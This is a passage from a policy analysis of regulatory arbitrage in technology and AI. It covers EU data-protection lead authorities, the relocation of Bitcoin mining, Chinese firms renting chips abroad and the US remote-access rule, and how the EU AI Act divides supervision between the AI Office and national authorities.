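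This would be a true jurisdictional gap, but it is not yet clear that one exists. The Board's opinion says the new lead authority continues the case, and the Rome judge assumed Ireland would take it over. A gap exists only if the DPC decides, or a court holds, that the DPC lacks power over the earlier conduct. Even if the DPC has that power, OpenAI has gained time, and the DPC must decide for itself whether to pursue a case that Italy had already finished.

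OpenAI formed its Irish subsidiary six days before the Garante's ban, so the dates don't show that it went to Ireland to escape the Italian regulator. The court made no finding about its motives, and a company with customers throughout Europe has an ordinary reason to want one regulator instead of thirty. Still, under the judgment, a company facing a fine has a strong reason to set up an establishment, and to have it recognised, before the regulator decides.

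### A fine that needed no lead authority

The Garante kept acting against technology companies after it lost the OpenAI case. On 14 November 2026 it announced an €805 million fine on Meta's Irish company, more than the DPC had imposed on all companies in 2025. Facebook's Android app had been accessing photos and videos on Italians' phones without their consent in order to suggest what they might post, according to Xinhua's *Italy fines Meta 805 mln euros over access to Android users' data* (2026). Meta must switch the feature off by default within 60 days and ask users for separate permission.

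Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin, so under the GDPR the DPC would normally have led the case. The Garante instead used Article 122 of Italy's Privacy Code, which requires consent for access to information stored on a phone, whether or not the data leaves the phone. That article implements the ePrivacy Directive, an older EU law on electronic communications that has no one-stop shop. The Garante's jurisdiction therefore depended on the Italian user's phone, regardless of where Meta had its headquarters.

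Regulators can therefore also choose among laws when the facts allow it, which limits the benefit of a favourable lead authority, at least for companies whose software runs on people's devices. That choice would not have helped regulators much with the main question about ChatGPT, which was how OpenAI had used personal data to train a model on its own computers.

### Companies without a lead authority

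Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from the web and used them to build a facial recognition service, which it sold to police forces. It had no establishment in the EU, so no regulator took the lead. Between 2022 and 2024 the Italian, Greek, French and Dutch regulators each fined it €20 million or more for much the same conduct. Clearview maintained that EU law did not apply to it, and the regulators have struggled to collect the fines.

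These regulators had legal power over Clearview but little practical ability to use it. A single European regulator would also find it hard to collect money from a company with its staff and assets in the United States, so divided powers were not the main reason. But the division did lead four agencies to investigate the same database. Regulators had more success with customers they could reach. In 2021, for example, Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police for using Clearview.

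According to *Establish, Then Escape?*, about a dozen European regulators are investigating DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, in parallel because it too has no EU establishment. In January 2025, Italy ordered it to stop processing Italians' data after the company said that EU law did not apply to it. Regulators have some indirect influence, since most people get the app through Apple or Google, which have European offices. Berlin's data protection commissioner asked both companies in June 2025 to consider removing the app from their German app stores.

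If DeepSeek opened an Irish office and had it recognised just before one of these regulators fined the company, then under the Rome judgment the other investigations would have to move to Dublin as well. DeepSeek would gain a single regulator, but that regulator would have an office to inspect and perhaps assets to seize. The EU would benefit too, because a fine is easier to enforce against a company with a European business. How good the bargain is for the EU depends on how willing the lead authority is to act.

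### Crypto licences from Malta

Financial firms can choose their supervisor more directly through passporting, which the EU extended to crypto-assets in its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA). An exchange licensed in Malta can serve customers in Germany without a German licence.

Malta had regulated crypto firms under a similar national law since 2018, so its officials had experience that many other authorities lacked. Applicants may therefore have chosen Malta for its competence, its leniency, or both. On 10 July 2025, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU body that coordinates national financial regulators, published its findings on how the Maltese authority had licensed and begun to supervise one provider.

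The reviewers found that Malta's authority had good resources and supervised actively (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESMA peer review of CASP authorisation and supervision in Malta*, 2025). Their main criticism was that it had licensed the firm while important issues were unresolved (Sikder, *ESMA Reviews Malta's CASP Licensing, Flags Gaps in Crypto Oversight*, 2025). They could not understand why it had not made the firm correct key deficiencies before granting the licence (Agence Europe, *ESMA identifies where Maltese regulator failed in issuing authorisation*).

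The timing matters because an authority has the most influence over a firm before granting it a licence. Once Malta had issued the licence, the firm could operate in every other member state with the problems unresolved. Authorities there would have had to rely on Malta to fix them, or on their own limited powers to intervene.

The Maltese authority, the MFSA (2025), welcomed the review as confirming that it largely met expectations. The consultancy PwC likewise stressed in *Malta sets the standard* (2025) that Malta fully met them on resources and supervisory arrangements. Both are correct about the overall grades, but good resources make the early licence harder to excuse. The review can't show that Malta is more lenient than other countries, because ESMA looked closely at one firm there and did not compare it with similar firms elsewhere. ESMA also advised every national authority to take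 more care with certain parts of the licensing process, which suggests it did not see the problem as purely Maltese.

In September 2025, the French, Italian and Austrian market regulators called for ESMA to supervise the largest crypto firms directly. In December, the European Commission proposed moving the supervision of all crypto-asset service providers to ESMA. Malta opposes centralisation, and the proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council. The proposal would remove firms' choice of supervisor, which the EU did not do for cars or personal data. The AI Act is a closer precedent, because it makes the European Commission the only enforcer of its rules on general-purpose AI models, though it leaves most AI systems to national authorities (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*).

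## Whether computing and AI firms move when rules change, 2021 to 2026

A crypto exchange seeking a Maltese licence had to move little besides paperwork, but Bitcoin miners had to find new sites for warehouses full of machines when China banned their business in June 2021. Many found them within months, and their move is a well-measured case of computing leaving a country because of a rule. The evidence on AI developers is thinner, and much of it concerns laws unrelated to AI safety.

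### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that guess at the answer to a numerical puzzle, and the winner of each round earns new coins. Analysts measure the network's total computing power, or hashrate, in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses.

China still had a little under half of this power in April 2021. Its share had been shrinking for at least a year, according to The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded*, so the ban sped up a shift that had already begun.

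The network's hashrate fell to 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021. By 21 December it was back to 194 EH/s, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248 EH/s, as the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports. The United States gained most. Its share had doubled from 10.6 to 21.8 percent in the first half of 2021, and it kept rising after the ban. The centre's figures for the months that followed show how unevenly the recovery was spread:

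| Country | Share of hashrate, August 2021 (%) | Share of hashrate, January 2022 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 35.4 | 37.8 |
| China | 0 | 21.1 |
| Kazakhstan | 18.1 | 13.2 |
| Canada | 9.6 | 6.5 |
| Russia | 11.2 | 4.7 |

A country's share of hashrate can fall even if no miners leave. Canada's hashrate rose slightly over these months, but its share fell because the rest of the network grew faster. The figures also do not separate machines shipped out of China from new ones that an American company would have bought anyway.

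Miners considered more than whether mining was banned. Over half of the American hashrate was in Georgia, Texas and Kentucky, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance suggests cheap electricity, available space and favourable state laws as possible reasons. Kazakhstan attracted many miners at first. Then it had repeated power cuts and a week without internet, and the government raised mining taxes and pursued unregistered operators. Russia had plenty of energy and was close to China, yet its hashrate fell by about a third, perhaps because its central bank wanted mining banned.

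The reported hashrate of zero for China in August 2021 is almost certainly wrong. In September it jumped to 30 EH/s, which made China the world's second-largest mining country again, and nobody could have found or built enough hidden sites in one month. The centre locates miners by the internet addresses they use to connect to mining pools, which are groups that combine their computing power and share the rewards. A miner can disguise that address with a virtual private network (VPN). The centre thinks many Chinese miners never stopped. They probably used foreign addresses at first, then grew confident enough to use Chinese ones, which also let them earn slightly more because the connection is faster. Some of the hashrate credited to other countries that summer was therefore probably still in China.

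The Bitcoin data are good evidence that computing can move across borders within half a year, but weaker evidence of how much moved. They also show that a government can lose track of an activity that has stayed inside its borders. But China banned mining altogether, so miners could only leave, hide or close. A law that requires AI developers to test their models and report accidents gives them much less reason to do any of these.

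### Why AI training is harder to relocate

Each mining machine works independently, so its owner can unplug it, ship it to Texas and switch it on in any building with enough power and a modest internet connection.

Companies train the largest AI models on many thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the chips need very fast links and usually sit in the same building or a few connected ones. These data centres also need heavy cooling and as much electricity as a city, and both can take years to arrange. The most advanced chips come mainly from American designers, and many countries can import them only with a US licence. Moving a working data centre to avoid a new rule is therefore very expensive.

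Researchers, however, do not have to be near the chips, so a developer can keep its staff where they are and rent computing power in another country for its next model. The data centre's owner pays to build it, and the developer moves only its data and instructions. Chinese AI companies have done this on a large scale.

### Chinese developers that rented chips abroad

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. But if a Malaysian data centre bought Nvidia chips lawfully and kept them in Malaysia, a developer in Beijing could generally use them over the internet. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that this was allowed because no controlled item had been exported to China. Blacklisted companies still needed a licence, and nobody could lawfully hide who controlled the customer or smuggle the chips into China.

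Many Chinese companies settled on a compromise known in the industry as "training abroad and running at home", according to 华尔街见闻's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, a Chinese business report from August 2026. They did the training, which takes the most powerful chips, in foreign data centres and served users from data centres in China.

Southeast Asia took most of this business. In Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, contracted data centre capacity rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to over 2,300. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026) estimates in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that 32 percent of working capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China through known owners and tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the figure would be 63 percent. The range is wide because there are no public data on who rents what.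 She also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented foreign capacity makes up 23 percent of China's total computing power in 2026.

Export controls do not explain all of Johor's growth. *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026) describes American technology giants spending billions of dollars on data centres in Malaysia alongside Chinese ones, and the American companies have no export ban to avoid. Singapore had also paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because they used so much land and power. Still, Chinese firms dominate the region's rental market, and industry sources link their demand to the controls. Regulation clearly moved Chinese training runs, but it was only one of several reasons for building the data centres.

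The US government tolerated Chinese companies' remote use of export-controlled chips for years. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in May that the Commerce Department could have attached conditions on remote access to its chip export licences but historically had not. It suggested that the gap might be deliberate, since American officials could watch what Chinese companies were doing, American cloud providers kept the business, and the government could still threaten to close the gap later. In July a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI of training its model on Nvidia chips in Thailand to get around the controls. In August the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reportedly began reviewing such arrangements.

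A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate remote access itself. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and by late July it was awaiting a Senate vote. BIS acted first, with a new rule that took effect on 19 November. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule should stop anyone from circumventing existing restrictions through "data centers in third countries".

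The rule still controls chips, but it now depends on who will use them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence to ship or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip capacity. This is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a very small number for an AI data centre. Capacity in linked data centres is added together, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by spreading a customer's work across them.

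Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Separately, chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the buyer is American. Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal are open to challenge, so courts may have to decide how much BIS could forbid without the new act.

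The restriction now applies based on where a company is headquartered, so a Chinese developer can no longer avoid it by operating in another country unless it also moves its parent company. BIS has less power over data centres in the United States, because sales to companies operating there are not exports, even if those companies have foreign parents.

The first effects appeared within two weeks. Nvidia told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027. According to people familiar with the plans cited in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), it is now considering shifting up to half of its Nvidia purchase and rental budget to Chinese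 suppliers, and Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. Moonshot warned that it might need more than a year between major models instead of six months.

These are early signs from anonymous sources and from companies with a reason to exaggerate the damage. The companies are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. If they bring training back to China, American law will have caused them to move their work twice in a few years, and after the second move nobody in Southeast Asia will be able to inspect the machines either.

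Chinese developers had a much stronger motive to move their training than a safety rule would give them, because the controls denied them the best chips. Garcia Herrero reports that two leading Chinese alternatives perform 55 to 75 percent below the H100. The case shows that a developer can train its models in a different place from where it works, and can arrange this within a couple of years if data centres are available, but not that it would go to the same trouble to avoid publishing a safety plan.

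### xAI's turbines on two sides of a state line

In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre called Colossus in a former appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee. The local grid could not deliver enough electricity quickly, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. The county health department, which issues air pollution permits there, treated the turbines as temporary equipment that needed no permit for up to a year. Under this exemption, xAI needed to move only its power supply, not its data centre. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposes the project, counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs in spring 2025. That July the county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines.

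The same summer, xAI took over a disused power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, to supply a second data centre in Memphis. Mississippi officials also let the company run turbines as temporary equipment without a permit. Environmental groups argue that federal clean air law, which applies in both states, allows no such exemption.

xAI's turbines in Mississippi are poor evidence of forum shopping. The company had already run turbines without a permit in Tennessee, so leniency in Mississippi was not new to it. The Mississippi site, an old power plant a few miles from the data centre, was also attractive in its own right. How quickly the site could supply power explains the choice at least as well as regulation does, although growing opposition in Memphis may have made a site in another state more appealing.

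Whatever xAI's motive, the state border divided responsibility for the project. People in south Memphis live near turbines across the state line that their county cannot regulate, while the data centre that uses the power is in Tennessee. Neither state's officials were regulating the AI models. But if an air pollution rule can lead a company to split one project between two states, an AI law that applies according to where a data centre is located could have the same problem.

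### Products held back from Europe

In the EU, AI companies have mostly held products back rather than moved operations out. Google launched its Bard chatbot there in July 2023, months after the US, because the Irish data protection regulator had wanted more information about privacy first. In June 2024 Apple said it would withhold some AI features from European iPhones because of the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest platforms. European users got most of them in spring 2025.

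Meta went further in July 2024, when it said it would not release its new multimodal models, which can handle images as well as text, in the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. At the time it was arguing with European regulators about training AI on people's public posts. Its licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the multimodal models, though they could still use products that others had built with them.

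Google delayed Bard and Apple delayed its features in the EU, but only Meta withheld a model there permanently. All three companies were worried about privacy or competition law. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, so these cases provide little evidence of how companies respond to those duties.

The cost of complying with the AI Act gives a large company little reason to stay out of the EU. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance for some AI systems could cost as much as €400,000 and raise development costs by up to 17 percent. That might keep a start-up out, but a company that spends billions on chips is unlikely to give up its European customers to save that much. It might, however, do so to avoid redesigning a model, disclosing its training data or risking a fine of up to 7 percent of its global revenue.

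Withholding a product from Europe also leaves the rest of the company's work unchanged, which is the opposite of the Brussels effect, where companies adopt EU rules worldwide. Meta trained the same models in the same places and released them outside Europe. European users lost a product and any risks that came with it, but any danger from developing the models, such as theft, stayed where it was.

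### OpenAI and California

The best-known report of a leading AI company considering leaving a state concerns OpenAI. It began as a charity and later put its business into a company that the charity controlled. In 2025 it wanted to reorganise that company so that investors could hold ordinary shares. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could challenge the plan because they protect charitable assets. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California as a last resort if opposition there blocked the plan. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave.

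OpenAI stayed in California. In October, both attorneys general allowed a revised plan to go ahead, with conditions on safety and on the charity's control. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced that the company had also committed to remaining in the state.

OpenAI did not move, and the report describes a private discussion, not a public threat. The dispute was about charity law. Moving the headquarters might not have helped, since OpenAI had built up its assets in California and would still have faced Delaware authorities. It would also have had to persuade researchers to leave the San Francisco area, where competitors would gladly have hired them. The Cambridge biotechnology companies of the 1980s stayed close to molecular biologists for much the same reason.

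Even so, Bonta presented OpenAI's promise to stay as something he had won. A state official who values a company's presence enough to bargain for it may also go easier on the company, and the company loses almost nothing by letting him worry. The main risk to California may therefore be that talk of leaving affects its laws and officials, and this effect is much harder to measure than a departure.

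### Saudi Arabia's offer to foreign data centres

A government can also try to attract computing by offering a different legal system. Estonia and Luxembourg set the precedent in 2017 with an agreement on what became known as a data embassy. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* describes this as a data centre that is physically in one country but legally controlled from outside it, usually by a foreign state.

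Saudi Arabia proposed a much broader version in April 2025. Its draft Global AI Hub Law would create three types of hub, one of them operated solely by a foreign government, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025). The aim is to attract private companies as well as governments. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) says the data centres could host a foreign entity's data, software and services under a foreign country's laws.

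Access to chips was an important part of the appeal of Saudi Arabia's draft law on embassy status for data centres. Analysts and people in the industry told Computer Weekly that this status could help the kingdom get American AI chips that export controls would otherwise keep out. Saudi Arabia secured a chip deal without the law. In May 2025 the United States dropped planned global chip controls, and Nvidia announced a deal to send 18,000 advanced chips to a Saudi state-owned company. The draft was still under review in June 2026, according to Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), so any Saudi data centre built by then was built without the law in force.

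No frontier developer is known to have used a Saudi hub, or any similar zone, to escape safety rules. The proposal would not be very useful for that purpose, because a company that ran a hub under American law would still have whatever duties that law imposed. If it sold the resulting model in Europe, European rules on sales would also apply.

If a foreign company trained a dangerous model in a Saudi hub governed by its home country's law, that law would apply, but there might be nobody able to enforce it. Saudi inspectors might have no right to enter, and the home country would have no inspection staff in the kingdom and perhaps no agreement on access to the site. Each government could reasonably expect the other to deal with an accident.

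## How the EU AI Act divides supervision, 2021 to 2026

A company that trains its models outside Europe, for example in a Saudi hub, comes under the EU's AI Act if it places them on the European market. Its supervisor depends on what it sells. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems, the products that companies build on models, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 has moved supervision of a large group of these systems to the AI Office.

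### Why Brussels supervises the models

When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it expected national authorities to do nearly all the enforcement, and its draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The draft copied the approach of EU product law, in which national officials check toys, lifts and medical devices against common rules, an approach that suits products with a definite use. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models, and in the compromise of December 2023 they gave the Commission sole power to enforce those rules.

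The Act's main stated reason for this choice is to pool expertise. The same model can underlie thousands of products in every member state, so 27 authorities would otherwise have had to examine the same few models, and most would have struggled to hire people who could do it. The choice also means that a developer cannot pick its models' supervisor by deciding where to put its European headquarters, as it can in data protection.

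Lawmakers kept national authorities in charge of supervising AI systems, with no lead authority. Many of these authorities already supervised banks, hospitals or machinery. French officials can act against a system on sale in France whether its maker is in Paris or Valletta, so a company gains little by moving. But the quality of supervision may vary between countries. Marcelin calls the Act's supervisory structure a hybrid and reports that researchers consider its decentralised side dominant, which could lead to uneven enforcement.

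The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026, a year after those rules took effect. It can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. It sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

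### Which models the rules cover

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines added a numerical threshold, absent from the Act, for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. A model normally qualifies if its developer trained it with more than 10²³ floating point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic calculations) and it can generate language, images or video. A model that only plays chess does not qualify, even if its training exceeded that threshold.

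A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable internal values) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) it learns from. By this estimate, a model with ten billion parameters trained on two trillion tokens uses 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, just over the threshold. The developer of such a model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these requirements.

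The Act sets a higher threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, for models that may pose systemic risks, such as large-scale harm to public safety. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would just cross it. According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but otherwise it must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

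Developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing, so a dangerous model could stay below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. The Commission can therefore designate a model below it if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can also change the threshold. Both powers depend on officials finding out about the model, which is harder when its training compute is too low to trigger notification by the developer.

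Many companies adapt another firm's model by training it further. Under the 2025 guidelines, such a company becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that means more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which hardly any start-up could afford. A company that doesn't know the original figure uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. A company that becomes a provider this way is responsible only for its own changes.

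This rule spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but compute is a poor measure of how much a change matters for safety. Someone can use a tiny fraction of the original compute to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the rule would not make them a model provider. If they sold a product based on the altered model, national authorities would normally supervise it.

Under the guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes its model from the EU market but another company builds it into a product for sale there, the second company takes on the model provider's duties.

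Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. When the Commission published the first signatories in August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral had signed the whole Code. Meta had refused, and xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. No major Chinese developer was on the list. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties, but must find another way to convince the Commission that it meets them. The 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to give a code "general validity" throughout the EU by a legal act, so the Code will stay voluntary.

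### What the amendment did to Article 75

Article 75 of the Act covers AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. The original version gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over these systems, but did not make those powers exclusive. The AI Office and a national authority might both have investigated the same system, or each might have left it to the other.

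The Commission proposed a change in November 2025, and Parliament passed the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57. The text entered into force three days after its publication on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The AI Office's new powers applied from 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the AI Office exclusive competence over systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system. Without the reference to groups, a developer could have changed its supervisor by having a subsidiary sell the product. The AI Office is also the only supervisor of AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, or that qualify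 as one themselves. EU law sets the threshold for these services at 45 million monthly users in the EU.

National authorities keep four kinds of system even if the model's developer made them:

- systems related to products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as medical devices, toys, cars and machinery;
- safety systems for critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water or electricity;
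- systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions, insofar as they fall under Article 74(6);
- systems for the administration of justice.

These exceptions don't apply to AI in a very large platform or search engine, which the AI Office still supervises. The AI Office's exclusive power covers only the company that provides a system and users in the same corporate group. National authorities supervise other users, and the European Data Protection Supervisor supervises EU institutions.

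The exception for police and border authorities seems to contain a drafting mistake. It refers to Article 74(6), which concerns only financial institutions, while police and border systems come under Article 74(8). Read literally, the exception could never apply to a police force. The European Parliament and Council wrote in the preamble that they wanted to preserve specialised national supervision, so they probably meant to include the police. The mistake matters little unless police forces develop their own general-purpose models.

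The amendment also sets out the AI Office's powers over the systems it supervises. Its officials can order access to a system, enter a company's premises, make a company's promises legally binding and fine it for breaking the rules. A company that resists an inspection faces a further daily penalty of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover. But the officials can enter only premises in the EU, so they could not inspect a laboratory in San Francisco. The rules on models provide for document requests and evaluations but not for inspections of premises, even in the EU.

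### Who supervises the same agent in four settings

Suppose a developer has a model that can run an AI agent (a program that reads documents, plans its own steps and recommends decisions). The AI Office supervises the model in every case below, but the agent's supervisor varies.

| Setting | Who supervises the agent's maker | Who supervises the organisation using it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer sells the agent | AI Office | National market surveillance authority |
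| A start-up builds the agent on another firm's model | National market surveillance authority | National market surveillance authority |
| A bank uses the developer's agent to assess loan applicants | AI Office | National financial supervisor |
| A manufacturer builds the agent into a medical device | National authority for medical devices | National authority for medical devices |

The start-up may have to deal with several national authorities, one in each country where it sells the agent. If one of them cannot get information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. If the agent becomes part of a very large platform, the AI Office takes over supervision. The developer's size does not affect who supervises the agent. National authorities supervise an assistant that Microsoft builds on an OpenAI model, provided the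 two companies count as separate undertakings. But the AI Office supervises the same assistant inside Bing, a designated search engine.

In the bank's case, two supervisors share responsibility for one product. If the agent rejects too many loan applicants from one ethnic group, the cause may be the developer's design or the way the bank set it up, and neither supervisor can investigate both companies. The financial supervisor is responsible only where the bank's use is directly connected with its financial services, so a different national authority would normally supervise the agent's use in ranking job applicants. If the bank had developed both the model and the agent itself, the exception for financial institutions would leave the loan agent with the financial supervisor.

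The device authority still supervises a medical device even if the model's developer makes the whole product. Cars and aircraft are largely outside the AI Act, because lawmakers intend to write equivalent requirements into the laws that already govern them. The amendment also moved machinery into this category, and the Commission must have the new machinery requirements in place by 2 August 2028.

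Much of this division has little practical effect yet, because the same amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk uses such as lending to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Until then, supervisors of AI systems mostly enforce the Act's transparency rules and its bans, such as the one on manipulative AI.

Once the duties apply, a report of an accident could go to a country other than the one where it happened. The Act normally requires the maker of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the authority where it happened. If the AI Office supervises the system, the maker reports to the AI Office instead, which must pass the information to the country where the maker or its legal representative is based. If an agent from an American company with an Irish representative harmed people in Spain, the amendment would guarantee that the Irish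 authorities were informed, but not the Spanish authorities. Spanish officials might still learn of it from the organisation that used the agent, which has its own duty to report.

### How many supervisors are ready

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify high-risk systems. Marcelin reports that in March 2026 the European Commission's list of national contact points still covered only eight of the 27 member states. An undated version of the list, the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, also has eight entries and marks those for Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain as awaiting a final national decision.

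The Commission's undated list makes the delay look somewhat worse than it is. By 17 June, nine countries had designated both kinds of authority, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, but four of them (Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta) are missing from the list. Another 12 countries, including Germany, France and Spain, had a draft law, an announcement or one of the two authorities. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had not designated either.

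*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) mapped 41 market surveillance authorities and 28 notifying authorities as of 1 September. This later count is harder to interpret because it covers 30 countries, the 27 EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and because it counts authorities instead of countries that are ready. One country can have many authorities, and Ireland alone has designated 15 bodies for market surveillance. The mapping also names main authorities for Austria and Belgium, so either those governments acted over the summer or some entries are bodies they are expected to appoint but have not yet appointed.

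About two thirds of the countries in the mapping have divided supervision among existing regulators. Their staff already know fields such as banking or medicines, but a company may have to find out which of several bodies in a country is responsible for its product.

A jurisdictional gap can open when a member state has not appointed an authority to enforce the AI Act. If a start-up sells a banned system only in that country, no official there can enforce the Act against it. The AI Office can act only if the start-up also made the model the system runs on, or if the system is part of a very large platform. The Commission can bring proceedings against the member state for failing to appoint an authority, but these usually take years. Other laws, such as data protection law, may still apply.

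The AI Office has the legal powers but few people to use them. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The unit is only part of the AI Office, but it does the work that national authorities would find hardest to replace. Ireland's data protection regulator had about eight times as many staff at the end of 2025, though it also handles ordinary complaints.

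AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech report from September, also gives the number of officials as 36. It describes an open letter in which eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission to have 160 people by 2030. The report predicts that officials will mostly react to complaints until the team grows. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) says that in October the Commission was facing criticism within Europe over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

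The amendment requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but sets no figure and leaves funding to the normal budget process. The Office can also appoint outside experts, use national officials if their agencies agree, and recover its full costs from companies that have broken the rules. These measures would not help much if the Office could not hire enough people able to judge the outside experts' work.

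### Whether to centralise further

The best reason for having the AI Office supervise these systems is that a fault in an agent may come from the model, the software around it or both. When one company makes the model and the software, a single supervisor can trace the fault through them, and the company cannot tell each of two authorities that the fault lies in the part the other supervises. The European Parliament and Council cite coherence and the reach of these systems. The Commission also has less reason than a national authority to protect any one country's jobs.

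Centralising supervision also changes certification. When a system under the AI Office needs an outside assessment before sale, the company must apply to the Commission, which assigns the work to a certification body acting on its behalf. The company still pays that body but cannot choose it, so the body does not depend on the company for the job.

But exclusive power removes a second check. A national authority that suspects a breach can send the AI Office a reasoned request, which the AI Office must answer within four months. If the AI Office decides not to act, the national authority cannot take the case itself. American states were in much the same position with national banks after 2004. Because 36 people cannot look into every request, a rule meant to make responsibility clear could create a jurisdictional gap, in which a national authority has the time and staff to deal with a problem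 but is not allowed to.

Critics can also question the AI Office's independence. The Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially, but the AI Office is legally the Commission. The Commission is a political body that promotes European AI and manages trade relations with the United States, where most of the companies it supervises are based. Uuk reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, has acknowledged the US government's opposition to international AI rules but promised to keep enforcing the EU's own. There is no public evidence that trade relations have affected an AI Act case, but the Office's enforcement powers are only four months old.

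The argument for centralising supervision is stronger for models than for systems, because a model is the same in every member state and few people can evaluate it. The harm a system does depends more on who uses it and for what, which a local authority may find easier to see. The amendment partly reflects this difference by leaving most users, and products such as medical devices, to national officials. The arrangement would be safer still if a national authority could act when the AI Office declined a case for lack of staff.

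### Choosing among national sandboxes

Companies may still be able to choose a lenient authority through regulatory sandboxes, programmes in which they develop and test a system under official guidance before selling it. Every member state must have access to at least one by 2 August 2027, a year later than first planned. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith will not be fined for infringing the AI Act. It also receives a report on what it did in the sandbox, and authorities elsewhere must take that report "positively into account" when they check the product.

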